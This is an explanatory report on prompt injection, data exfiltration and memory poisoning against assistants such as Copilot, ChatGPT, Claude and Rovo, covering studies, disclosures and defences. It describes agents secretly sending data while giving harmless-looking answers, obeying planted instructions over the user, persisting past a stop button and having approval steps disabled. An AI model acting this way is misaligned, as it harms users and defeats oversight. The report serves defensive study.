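Demonstrations show that data can get out, but they give little evidence of how often planted text will make a model send it. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Silent Egress* with an agent they built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and gave the model its text, along with a made-up secret and a tool for making web requests. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled, and they checked the server's log to see whether a request had arrived.

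The researchers placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and told the model to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. A request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%).

| Position of the instruction | Direct page, secret sent whole (30 runs) | All combinations (120 runs) |
|---|---|---|
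| Page title | 100% | 93% |
| Body text | 100% | 90% |
| Text of a link | 100% | 88% |
| Page description, which readers don't normally see | 97% | 81% |

The attack's position in the page made little difference, so a product that cleaned only the visible text would still be vulnerable to attacks placed elsewhere in the page. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model's final answer looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

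The agent also summarised harmless pages in 120 runs and never contacted the researchers' server. This was expected, because nothing in those pages referred to the server. A request in the log is therefore very strong evidence of a successful attack.

The results for the split secret are less trustworthy. Lan and colleagues report that some sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of these runs, but within the first three requests in only 16%. By their definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first. Splitting a secret may well help an attacker avoid filters, but these numbers don't show how much.

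Lan and colleagues deliberately made the attack easy by putting the secret in the model's context and giving it almost no standing developer instructions, so the 88% isn't a reliable rate for commercial assistants. The planted text was more realistic. Their example presents the request as a routine check needed for security, much like the business requirement that Copilot obeyed in Cato's tests. Lan and colleagues argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. The extra documents that Opus 4.7 leaked give this some support. But makers also train their larger models to resist planted instructions, and GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate in the test of web agents by Korgul and colleagues. Tests on a 7-billion-parameter model can't show which effect is larger. The finding about harmless-looking answers is more likely to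 apply to commercial assistants, since any agent can make a request in one step and write a normal summary in the next.

### Why a list of trusted domains fails

Lan and colleagues also tested defences, running each one 30 times. When they told the model never to follow instructions from web content, data still got out in 67% of runs. Marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. A list of four permitted domains stopped every attempt.

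This result is weaker evidence for such lists than it looks, because the attacker's server was on an obviously foreign domain and the attack did not try to go through a permitted site. Microsoft's policy included sites that would forward a request. In ReLeak, the browser correctly allowed the request to Bing, and Bing's server then made a second request to the attacker that did not pass through the browser.

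A list of trusted domains limits only which sites the assistant can contact directly. If one of those sites will fetch any address for anyone, the assistant can in practice reach the entire web through it.

Data can also leave without a browser. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a sandbox that blocked network access but relied on an outside service to move files in and out. The service fetched any address a program in the sandbox gave it, so a malicious program could send data out in the address and receive new commands in the returned file. The program could keep running even after the user pressed the stop button. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it had mitigated the flaw.

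Data can also leave through a trusted site if attackers can collect data there. Willison explains that in the Superhuman attack, the email assistant's policy allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms is on the same domain, and a simple request can record data in a form the attacker owns. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's agent could send files to an attacker's Anthropic account. An allowlist of domains can't block one customer's account while allowing another's on the same domain.

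Removing Bing from the list would block one route, but a large company's list can include hundreds of services. Somebody would have to know what each service does with an address it receives, and check again whenever one gains a feature. Rehberger recommends a method that Google and OpenAI already use, in which the assistant loads an address on its own only if the company's search index already contains it. A newly composed address ending with Maria's dentist appointment would not be in the index. Rehberger warns that small amounts of data can still get through, but the check covers the whole address, including the part that holds the secret.

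## Can one click or one page have a lasting effect?

Most of the attacks described so far end with the conversation or task they hijack. They can last much longer if the assistant has a memory, meaning information it keeps between conversations. Memory poisoning means writing an attacker's instruction or false fact into that memory.

### What an assistant remembers, and who can write it

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details the user has asked it to keep, such as a dietary preference. ChatGPT can also use information from past chats that the user never asked it to save. Microsoft 365 Copilot has both kinds, plus custom instructions, and Microsoft stores them all in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox.

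People other than the user can cause an agent to save something to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways that agents come to save something. Text that the agent reads may include an instruction to save it. The developer's standing instructions may tell the agent to keep whatever seems useful. The software may store a summary of a long conversation, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. A stranger's email or web page can influence all four if the model reads it before the agent saves anything.

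In later conversations, the product adds saved memories to the model's context. Some products include every memory, while others search for the relevant ones. A planted memory usually appears as a plain statement about the user, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise a page about boilers, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant save a note that her family always uses a certain repair firm. A month later her boiler breaks, and when she asks whom to call, the assistant names that firm. For the attack to work, the assistant had to save the note, retrieve it later and change its answer because of it. If each step worked half the time, the whole attack would work one time in eight.

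### Companies that ask to be remembered

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to get AI assistants to remember promotional instructions. Its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies had put the prompts in prefilled links, mostly behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A typical prompt asked the assistant to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store. Free tools supply the code for such buttons, which helps explain why so many unrelated companies used the same technique.

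Microsoft counted attempts in this study. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later answers changed. It says only that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that Copilot no longer showed some previously reported behaviours. Every prompt came from a real business, but the researchers were counting promotional prompts, so this doesn't show that criminals avoid the method.

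Microsoft also notes that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant whose memory marks a site as trusted may give extra weight to whatever strangers post there. The company whose button planted the memory could then unknowingly help an attacker.

### Why a new password does not undo it

CoSnitch, the attack on Copilot Personal, also involved a flaw in Copilot's memory. Varonis found that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could make Copilot write to its own memory and then return a normal-looking summary. In one demonstration, the planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known software flaw posed no risk.

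The memory remained after the user's password was changed, all login sessions were ended and the device was re-enrolled. Those steps lock out someone who has stolen a password or a session, but this attacker has neither. The planted text is stored in the victim's account, and Copilot uses it whenever the victim signs in. Varonis calls the effect permanent because Copilot's memories have no expiry date, though users can delete them in the settings if they think to look.

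Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, about eight months before Microsoft patched it. Blocking new writes to the assistant's memory doesn't remove text an attacker has already planted there, so anyone cleaning up after such an attack should also inspect it.

Deleting one entry may not be enough. Microsoft tells Microsoft 365 Copilot users to delete the saved memory and then separately remove what Copilot has inferred from past chats. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories made from it, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Switching memory off leaves the old chats in place, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user switches memory on again. The safest course is to delete both the memory and the conversation that produced it.

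### How often a planted memory changes later behaviour

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured the three stages separately on six models. They tested the write stage with 700 false memories, each paired with a document from one of 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these memories, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs and 200 were about actions an agent should take. One language model wrote a reusable attack text, and another criticised its failures until the text worked well. A write counted as successful only if the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning.

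For the later stages, the researchers placed 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests related to the false memory. The table shows memory writes when the model controlled its own memory, and how often the model acted on a false memory already in its context during a related request.

| Model | Preference stored | Preference acted on | Agent action stored | Agent action carried out |
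|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest false preferences but, once they were stored, acted on them more often than either GPT model. The product around the model also affects how many are stored. When a separate program decided what to save, the share of false preferences saved fell for every model, to 75% for GPT-5.5 and 14% for Claude.

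A program that selected relevant memories chose the false one for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones. With all three stages combined, the attack changed 41–74% of related conversations and 3–66% of related agent tasks. It changed at most 1% of unrelated conversations and at most 5% of unrelated agent tasks.

The researchers also tried the attack on live websites, where it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these results show that the flaw exists in real products but not how often an untested attack would succeed.

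Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark has 3,240 test cases in six classes of attack, from plain commands to fabricated records of past tasks. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's instruction in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, the instruction changed a later response in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

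The same model ran both agents, so the difference comes from their design. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its stored memory into the model's context at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES's approach makes it better at long projects, so its developers are unlikely to change it. Both sets of figures may be somewhat unrealistic for email, Slack and web pages, because in those tests the researchers gave the hostile text to the agent directly instead of letting the agent fetch it.

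### What a successful write does not tell a tester

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of planted text over much longer use. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through sequences of 5 to 60 office, travel, banking and chat tasks. In the first task, the researchers added one hostile instruction, such as to send money to an attacker, to the result of a tool call. They then monitored all the later tasks. They tested five open-source memory systems and ran the same sequences both with an empty memory and with about 50 harmless earlier conversations already stored.

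| Memory system | Write succeeded, filled memory | Later tasks affected, empty at start | Later tasks affected, filled memory | Runs with at least one affected task, filled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45% |

Attacks wrote planted text to a filled memory about as often as to an empty one, but the harm fell in every system, mainly because it had to retrieve that text from among many other memories. The harm fell most in Letta, which shows the model a small core of memories in every conversation. The planted text probably reached that core less often once other material was there.

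A tester who checked only whether planted text was stored would give Graphiti the worst score, although the text affected very few later tasks. Graphiti stores each session in full, but its search returns short facts extracted from the session. In one run that the researchers inspected, the planted text was stored word for word, but the search results did not include it.

An attack can also become much more effective without a higher write rate. In a separate experiment where each sequence stayed within one kind of task, the researchers used a second model to improve the hostile text for each memory system. On Letta, the share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46%, while the write rate fell from 99% to 96%.

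A low failure rate per task can still mean a high risk for each user. With Memora's filled memory, about one later task in 19 went wrong, but 45% of runs had at least one such task. The planted instruction was unlikely to affect most tasks, since an instruction about payments has no obvious use in a travel search. A tester who asks three unrelated questions after a successful write and sees nothing odd has therefore learned very little about whether the write has a lasting effect.

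If an outsider can write to an assistant's memory, that is a security fault the maker should fix, even if no harm follows in the test. But a successful write covers only the first of the three stages, so it is an incomplete estimate of harm. In these experiments, testing only on new accounts would also have overstated the harm to people with long histories, though it would be realistic for new customers.

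### Protecting the memory itself

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before saving anything that came from outside. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a more selective proposal from the security firm Forcepoint. The software would hold a new memory for confirmation if it contradicted an existing one, and would give a higher risk score to unfamiliar companies and wording meant to shape future behaviour. This would interrupt people less often, but TechRadar reports no measurements of its effect.

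Pulipaka and colleagues tested telling models not to form memories from outside content. A simple instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 95% of the false preferences. Automatically refined instructions cut the rate to 1%, but it rose to 15% when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence. On Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6% to 65%.

A filter that checks each new memory has a more basic limit, because a false fact can look exactly like a true one. For example, a filter can't tell from a sentence about how many playlists someone has that the number is wrong. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to a memory until they made up 1.2% of it. The share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A four-stage filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of the 360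 false statements.

Software can record where a memory came from without judging whether it is true. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this record has to stay outside the text the model writes. An instruction from a web page can become a note about the user's own habits when the model condenses what it has read. In one set of tests, this happened in at least 96% of cases. The paper's defence keeps a source label that the model cannot change, and blocks purchases, outgoing messages and similar actions unless the user has confirmed the memory behind them. No unauthorised action of this kind got through, and actions the user had confirmed still worked.

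That result depends on the labels being correct. The defence also lets outside memories inform ordinary answers, so it would not stop an assistant from favouring a company that had planted a recommendation.

A product could instead rank outside memories lower in every search, but Karunanidhi tested this in software from the author's own company and found no good setting. The default penalty did no better than no defence. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most outside content was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside, it excluded them completely, and accuracy fell to 4%.

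Defences also affect people who are never attacked. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy and at most 4.5% more text for the model to process. However, a filter that checked memories as the assistant retrieved them withheld at least one memory for 15% of questions, and a reviewer judged only 2 of 50 sampled removals justified. The test could not measure the effects of source checks because it treated every message as the user's own.

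Expiry dates would limit how long a planted memory lasts, and Copilot's lack of them made CoSnitch worse. None of these experiments measured the effect of expiry dates, and *MemPoison* (2026), another study of poisoned agent memory, leaves the fading of old memories to future work. A simple time limit would miss some planted text, because Yang and colleagues found that it spread into new memories in all five systems. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, with a new date. That record would therefore need to inherit the original memory's expiry date and source, and it should be deleted when a user deletes the original.

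## How strong is the public evidence, and have real attackers used these methods?

Most of the attacks described so far were reported by companies that sell protection for AI products and gain from worrying results. That incentive affects which results reach the public, but it doesn't make the findings false, and the assistants' makers have confirmed many of them.

A published attack shows that a chain of faults worked at least once on a real product, but it rarely shows how often. If an attack works one time in ten, a researcher who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. A video of that success would look the same as a video of an attack that works every time. PromptArmor's five successes in five trials on Copilot Cowork are an exception, but the sample is small.

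Researchers usually don't publish failed attempts to find flaws, so outsiders don't know how many there have been. The co-founder of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for flaws like EchoLeak. If the team had found nothing, it probably wouldn't have published a report.

This publication bias matters little for determining whether a flaw exists, because one successful attack is enough to show that it does. An attacker can also keep trying until something works. The bias matters much more for estimating how often attacks succeed or comparing products. For example, Varonis alone published three Copilot attacks in 2026, which may reflect how closely its researchers study Copilot as much as how weak the product is.

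### What counts as confirmation

The best check on a security company's account of a flaw is the response of the product's maker. Makers have reasons to deny flaws, so a fix or a bounty payment is strong evidence that the flaw was real. It is weaker evidence for the security company's claims about what an attacker could have stolen.

A CVE number shows that an organisation authorised to add flaws to the public catalogue, often the product's maker, accepted the report. It doesn't show that the attack was reliable or that anyone used it. A real flaw may also have no CVE number. The Hacker News (2026) found none for either Rovo flaw, although Atlassian had fixed one of them and paid $6,000 for the report.

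Independent reproduction is rare because the vulnerable version of a cloud assistant disappears when its maker changes the servers. With ordinary software, researchers can often install an old version and repeat the attack. The closest substitute is separate teams finding the same weakness. Varonis and Cato both got data out of Copilot through Bing, and Varonis and PromptArmor made Rovo leak data by different routes. The general mechanism is therefore much better established than any one company's account of how easily its attack works.

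Press coverage and official notices add less evidence than their number suggests. ThaiCERT, a national cybersecurity body, published *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, but the notice's stated source is an article in The Hacker News. TechRadar called ReLeak a "campaign" by hackers in its headline, then explained that researchers had found no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in the title of their case study, but the term applies only to the product it targeted, not to any use by real attackers.

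### How long the flaws stayed open

The table gives the main disclosures for five assistants. The times in brackets run from report to fix, and a dash marks an unknown.

| Attack and product | Reported | Fixed | Published | Severity | Abuse seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 (about 4 months) | 11 June 2025 | 9.3, critical | Microsoft: no customers affected |
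| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 (about 4½ months) | January 2026 | — | None reported |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | — | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 | Microsoft knew of none |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 (about 8 months) | 18 August 2026 | 8.8, high | Varonis saw none |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 (1 to 3½ months) | 3 December 2026 | 8.6 for one of three flaws | Cato knew of none |
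| AgentForger, ChatGPT | 4 days before the fix | June 2026 | — | — | None reported |
| Coerced insider, ChatGPT | — | By September 2026 | September 2026 | — | None reported |
| Calendar invitations, Gemini | February 2025 | Before publication | August 2025 | Up to critical, by the researchers' own scale | None reported |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise | June 2025 | By December 2025 | December 2025 | — | None reported |
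| ShadowPrompt, Claude extension | 26 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 (20 days) | 2026 | — | None reported |
| Claudy Day, Claude.ai | — | Hidden text by March 2026 | March 2026 | — | None reported |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 (246 days) | July 2026 | P2 | None reported |
| Hostile file, Rovo | 23 May 2026 | Not confirmed | 5 August 2026 | — | None reported |

The severity scores describe possible harm, not the quality of the evidence. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports a score of 8.8 for CoSnitch, but that doesn't mean its finders proved more than SearchLeak's did. P2 is the second-highest of five priority levels at Bugcrowd, a platform that handles flaw reports for companies, and doesn't convert directly into a CVSS score.

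RovoBlast has the most detailed timeline. In *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the researcher loacker records that 63 days passed before anyone assessed the report and set its priority, and another 183 before the fix. Neither Atlassian nor Microsoft has explained its eight-month delay. OpenAI fixed AgentForger in four days, so makers can sometimes move much faster, although some flaws are harder to fix safely.

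Researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing, so customers rarely learn of a flaw while it is open. On 1 January 2026, Microsoft, Atlassian and Anthropic had between them received reports of at least five flaws that were still unfixed and not yet public: Reprompt, CoSnitch, RovoBlast, ShadowPrompt and the preview flaw that Rehberger found in Copilot.

Makers fixed most of these flaws on their own servers, so customers got the fix at once without installing anything. But customers have no version number to check, and they can't easily tell whether the maker removed the underlying fault or only blocked the wording the researchers used. For example, The Hacker News notes that neither Rovo disclosure says whether the July fix affected the route through hostile files.

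TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes another fix that outsiders can't fully assess. Check Point, a security company, found that ChatGPT's code containers for different accounts could read and write notes in the same internal service. An attacker could leave instructions there and, if a victim's agent was led to read them, collect the victim's email from the same place. OpenAI confirmed that it had closed that path, but only OpenAI can check whether its containers share another service that could be used the same way.

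### What real attackers have tried

Google looked for planted instructions on the public web and published its results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, an outside archive that captures two to three billion pages a month. Software first selected pages containing well-known injection phrases. Many of these pages were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Google then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place, and people checked the results.

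Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to influence summaries, advertisements for a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed. The theft attempts were crude, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

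The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The monthly archives also vary in size, and Google doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The increase suggests growing interest in the method, but it measures planted text, not whether assistants followed it. The title of Help Net Security's article, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, is therefore stronger than Google's data can support.

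The archive contains no private email, calendar invitations or company files, and very little social media. A search for stock phrases would also miss instructions disguised as ordinary business requests. Google's study therefore could not have detected a campaign like EchoLeak. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) covered somewhat more by adding 3,346 snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. These snapshots can include pages that Common Crawl never reaches, but not private email.

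Criminals have used planted instructions at least once, but their target was an automated ad reviewer rather than a personal assistant. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, reported web-based injections in real use. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes one of Unit 42's examples, a scam page with hidden text meant to make the AI reviewer approve the page's advertising.

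Proofpoint, another security company, also found tools for sale on criminal forums in July 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not that the tools work. In one PDF, the instruction was in a place where an agent might never read it. Proofpoint thinks most criminals have had little reason to change methods because deceiving people still works well. That seems a better explanation for the shortage of known attacks than technical barriers, since researchers have got past so many of them.

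The clearest confirmed use of the method came from Alibaba Cloud. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company's official command-line tool returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name, email address and code repository, along with the agent's task and operating instructions. A developer discovered this during ordinary work with an agent. He repeated the requests from a separate program and found that the messages came from the genuine service, though another forum user could not reproduce them.

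Alibaba Cloud admitted on 2 December 2026 that it had sent the instructions, calling them a security measure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. The admission is unusually good evidence that a real organisation used prompt injection to request data from people's computers, but it doesn't show that any data was taken. The developer supplied nothing, no known agent complied, and the company has not disclosed whether it received any data. The 31 companies identified in Microsoft's memory study had also used prompt injection on real users, for promotion.

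As of 5 December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a criminal had stolen a user's data through one of the attacks in the table.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A company that reports "no evidence of exploitation" may have searched years of detailed logs, or may simply have received no complaints. The companies in the table rarely explain what they searched. Varonis can report that it saw no abuse of CoSnitch, but it can't see most activity on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's statements should carry more weight because Microsoft runs the service, though outsiders can't check those either.

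Many of these attacks would also be hard to notice. Varonis found that planting a CoSnitch memory created no log entry that security tools would flag, and that Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like its request for any other page.

Suppose, for illustration, that each successful theft had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance of every theft staying secret would be about 60% for ten thefts, but less than 1% for a hundred. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against large, careless campaigns, but only weak evidence against a few thefts from carefully chosen victims.

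The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but it lists only flaws that have a CVE number. The Hacker News found neither Rovo flaw in the catalogue. Neither has a CVE number, so their absence doesn't show whether attackers have used them.

An investigator would need several kinds of records to find out whether an attack happened, and the victim's organisation usually has only some of them.

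| Record | What it could reveal | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and browser logs | A link to an assistant with an unusually long or encoded prompt | The victim's organisation |
| Browser and network logs | Image requests to an unknown site, or odd requests to a service that forwards them | The victim's organisation |
| Assistant activity log | The prompt, the items retrieved, the tools used and the addresses opened | The maker, and customers if it shares the log |
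| Server-side fetch and sandbox logs | Requests that never crossed the customer's network | The maker |
| Memory history | When an entry appeared and what the assistant was reading at the time | The maker, if it keeps one |

For SearchLeak, ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for unusual search parameters in Copilot links and abnormal connections to Bing's image service. This is sensible, but encryption normally hides the part of a web address after the site's name from network equipment, so an ordinary network log would show a visit to Bing but not the stolen subject line. To see that, the organisation would need to record full addresses in the browser or decrypt its staff's traffic, which would reduce their privacy. Even then, it would not see the requests made through ReLeak's file and sandbox routes, because they left from Microsoft's servers.

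A canary is a unique fake secret that proves a leak if it appears outside the place it was stored, so it can expose a theft that no log recorded. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, describes a study in which the security company Dragos put canaries into about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Third parties visited the planted web addresses and used the planted cloud credentials. Dragos attributed this to compromised providers, unauthorised access to prompts and poor data handling, not to prompt injection. A canary placed in a mailbox could therefore prove a leak, but an investigator would still need the assistant's logs to show that a planted instruction had caused it.

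## Which defences work, and can the problem be solved?

An assistant's developer can try to keep malicious content out, limit what the assistant is allowed to do, or block the routes by which data could leave. Most defences of the first kind depend on a model judging text correctly. The other two kinds can be fixed rules in ordinary software, which apply whatever the model has read. Such rules are more dependable, but they block some things people want an assistant to do.

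### Keeping hostile text from taking effect

The best evidence that classifiers help against planted instructions comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The improvements included better classifiers and a better response when a classifier flags a possible attack. How much a classifier helps can apparently depend heavily on how good it is.

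Filters have more trouble with text that reads like ordinary business. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and that filters usually miss them. If an email claims that company policy requires a certain step, the filter has to detect a lie, often without knowing the policy.

Spotlighting marks outside text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model can tell it from the user's request. This adds almost no overhead. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts that marking can make injection harder. He is more wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

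Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this training for its browser agent. OpenAI trained a second model to write attacks, test them in a simulator and revise them after seeing how the agent reasoned and acted. It then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. In one of them, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the training helped.

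### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their programs generated hostile texts, scored the results, and produced new versions of the most promising ones. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

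The table shows their results for most of the defences against prompt injection. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can separate the task from the data | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
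| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | — | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | — | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and looks for the same actions | — | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

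Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous conditions, including large computing resources and, for the classifiers, the confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing a company would see much less. But attackers can often practise on their own account with the same product, as Zenity did with Comet, so a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a product would resist a determined attacker. Classifiers are still useful against careless attackers, as the researchers acknowledge.

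All 12 defences depend on how a model responds to the hostile text. The study didn't test any design in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow, so its results don't count against those designs.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. David C relays an "attractively simple" version of least privilege from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Under this rule, Maria's assistant couldn't open her calendar while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger couldn't open it either.

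This would stop the bake-sale attack however the stranger worded the email, but it would also stop Maria from having the assistant find a free afternoon and answer a genuine enquiry. Applied strictly, the principle would make a mail assistant much less useful.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent may have any two within one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the maker must provide another reliable check.

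Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The maker could remove one part of the attack chain by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from private data, or requiring the user to check any draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

The rule has no measured success rate, and Meta supports it only with worked examples. Its logic is sound for data theft, because a thief needs all three properties, but counting them correctly is hard. A developer might decide that an assistant cannot communicate externally because it cannot send email, and forget that the app loads images, which is how EchoLeak sent data out. Memory also complicates the count, because text that a stranger planted in one session can reappear in a later one that seems to contain only trusted material. Developers applying the rule should therefore treat memories of unknown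 origin as untrustworthy input.

Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. OpenAI says its agents ask before consequential acts such as completing a purchase or sending an email. This can stop a mistake that the user notices, but Meta acknowledges that someone may confirm a warning blindly. Two Zenity demonstrations provide the strongest evidence against relying on approval. An attack on Claude in Chrome worked even in the mode that asks before acting, and AgentForger switched the approval step off. Confirmation is more useful if software outside the model controls when the request appears and shows the real recipient and the exact data instead of the model's description of them.

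### Closing the exits

An assistant's maker can remove dangerous links and images from an answer before displaying it. This works only if the software recognises every form they can take and finishes removing them before the browser shows anything. EchoLeak used a form that Microsoft's filter did not recognise, and SearchLeak got past a similar safeguard because the browser displayed content before the cleaning had finished.

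A stricter rule is to load no outside images. Microsoft applied a general block of this kind to Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Users lose some pictures, but attackers have no trusted image host to misuse. Later Copilot products allowed images from some hosts, and EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak all used those hosts. Even a complete ban on images would not have blocked ReLeak's other two routes for sending data out, the generated file and the code sandbox.

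OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how the company checks whole web addresses. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records public addresses, and ChatGPT automatically opens only those. For any other address, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The check also stops attackers from using a trusted site that redirects elsewhere, a common way around lists of trusted domains.

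On Embrace The Red, Rehberger calls the check a significant improvement. Small leaks are still possible through the choice of which public addresses the agent opens. Storing pages for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session, would make these leaks harder. Rehberger is also concerned that a company may not use its own safeguard everywhere. OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of the check.
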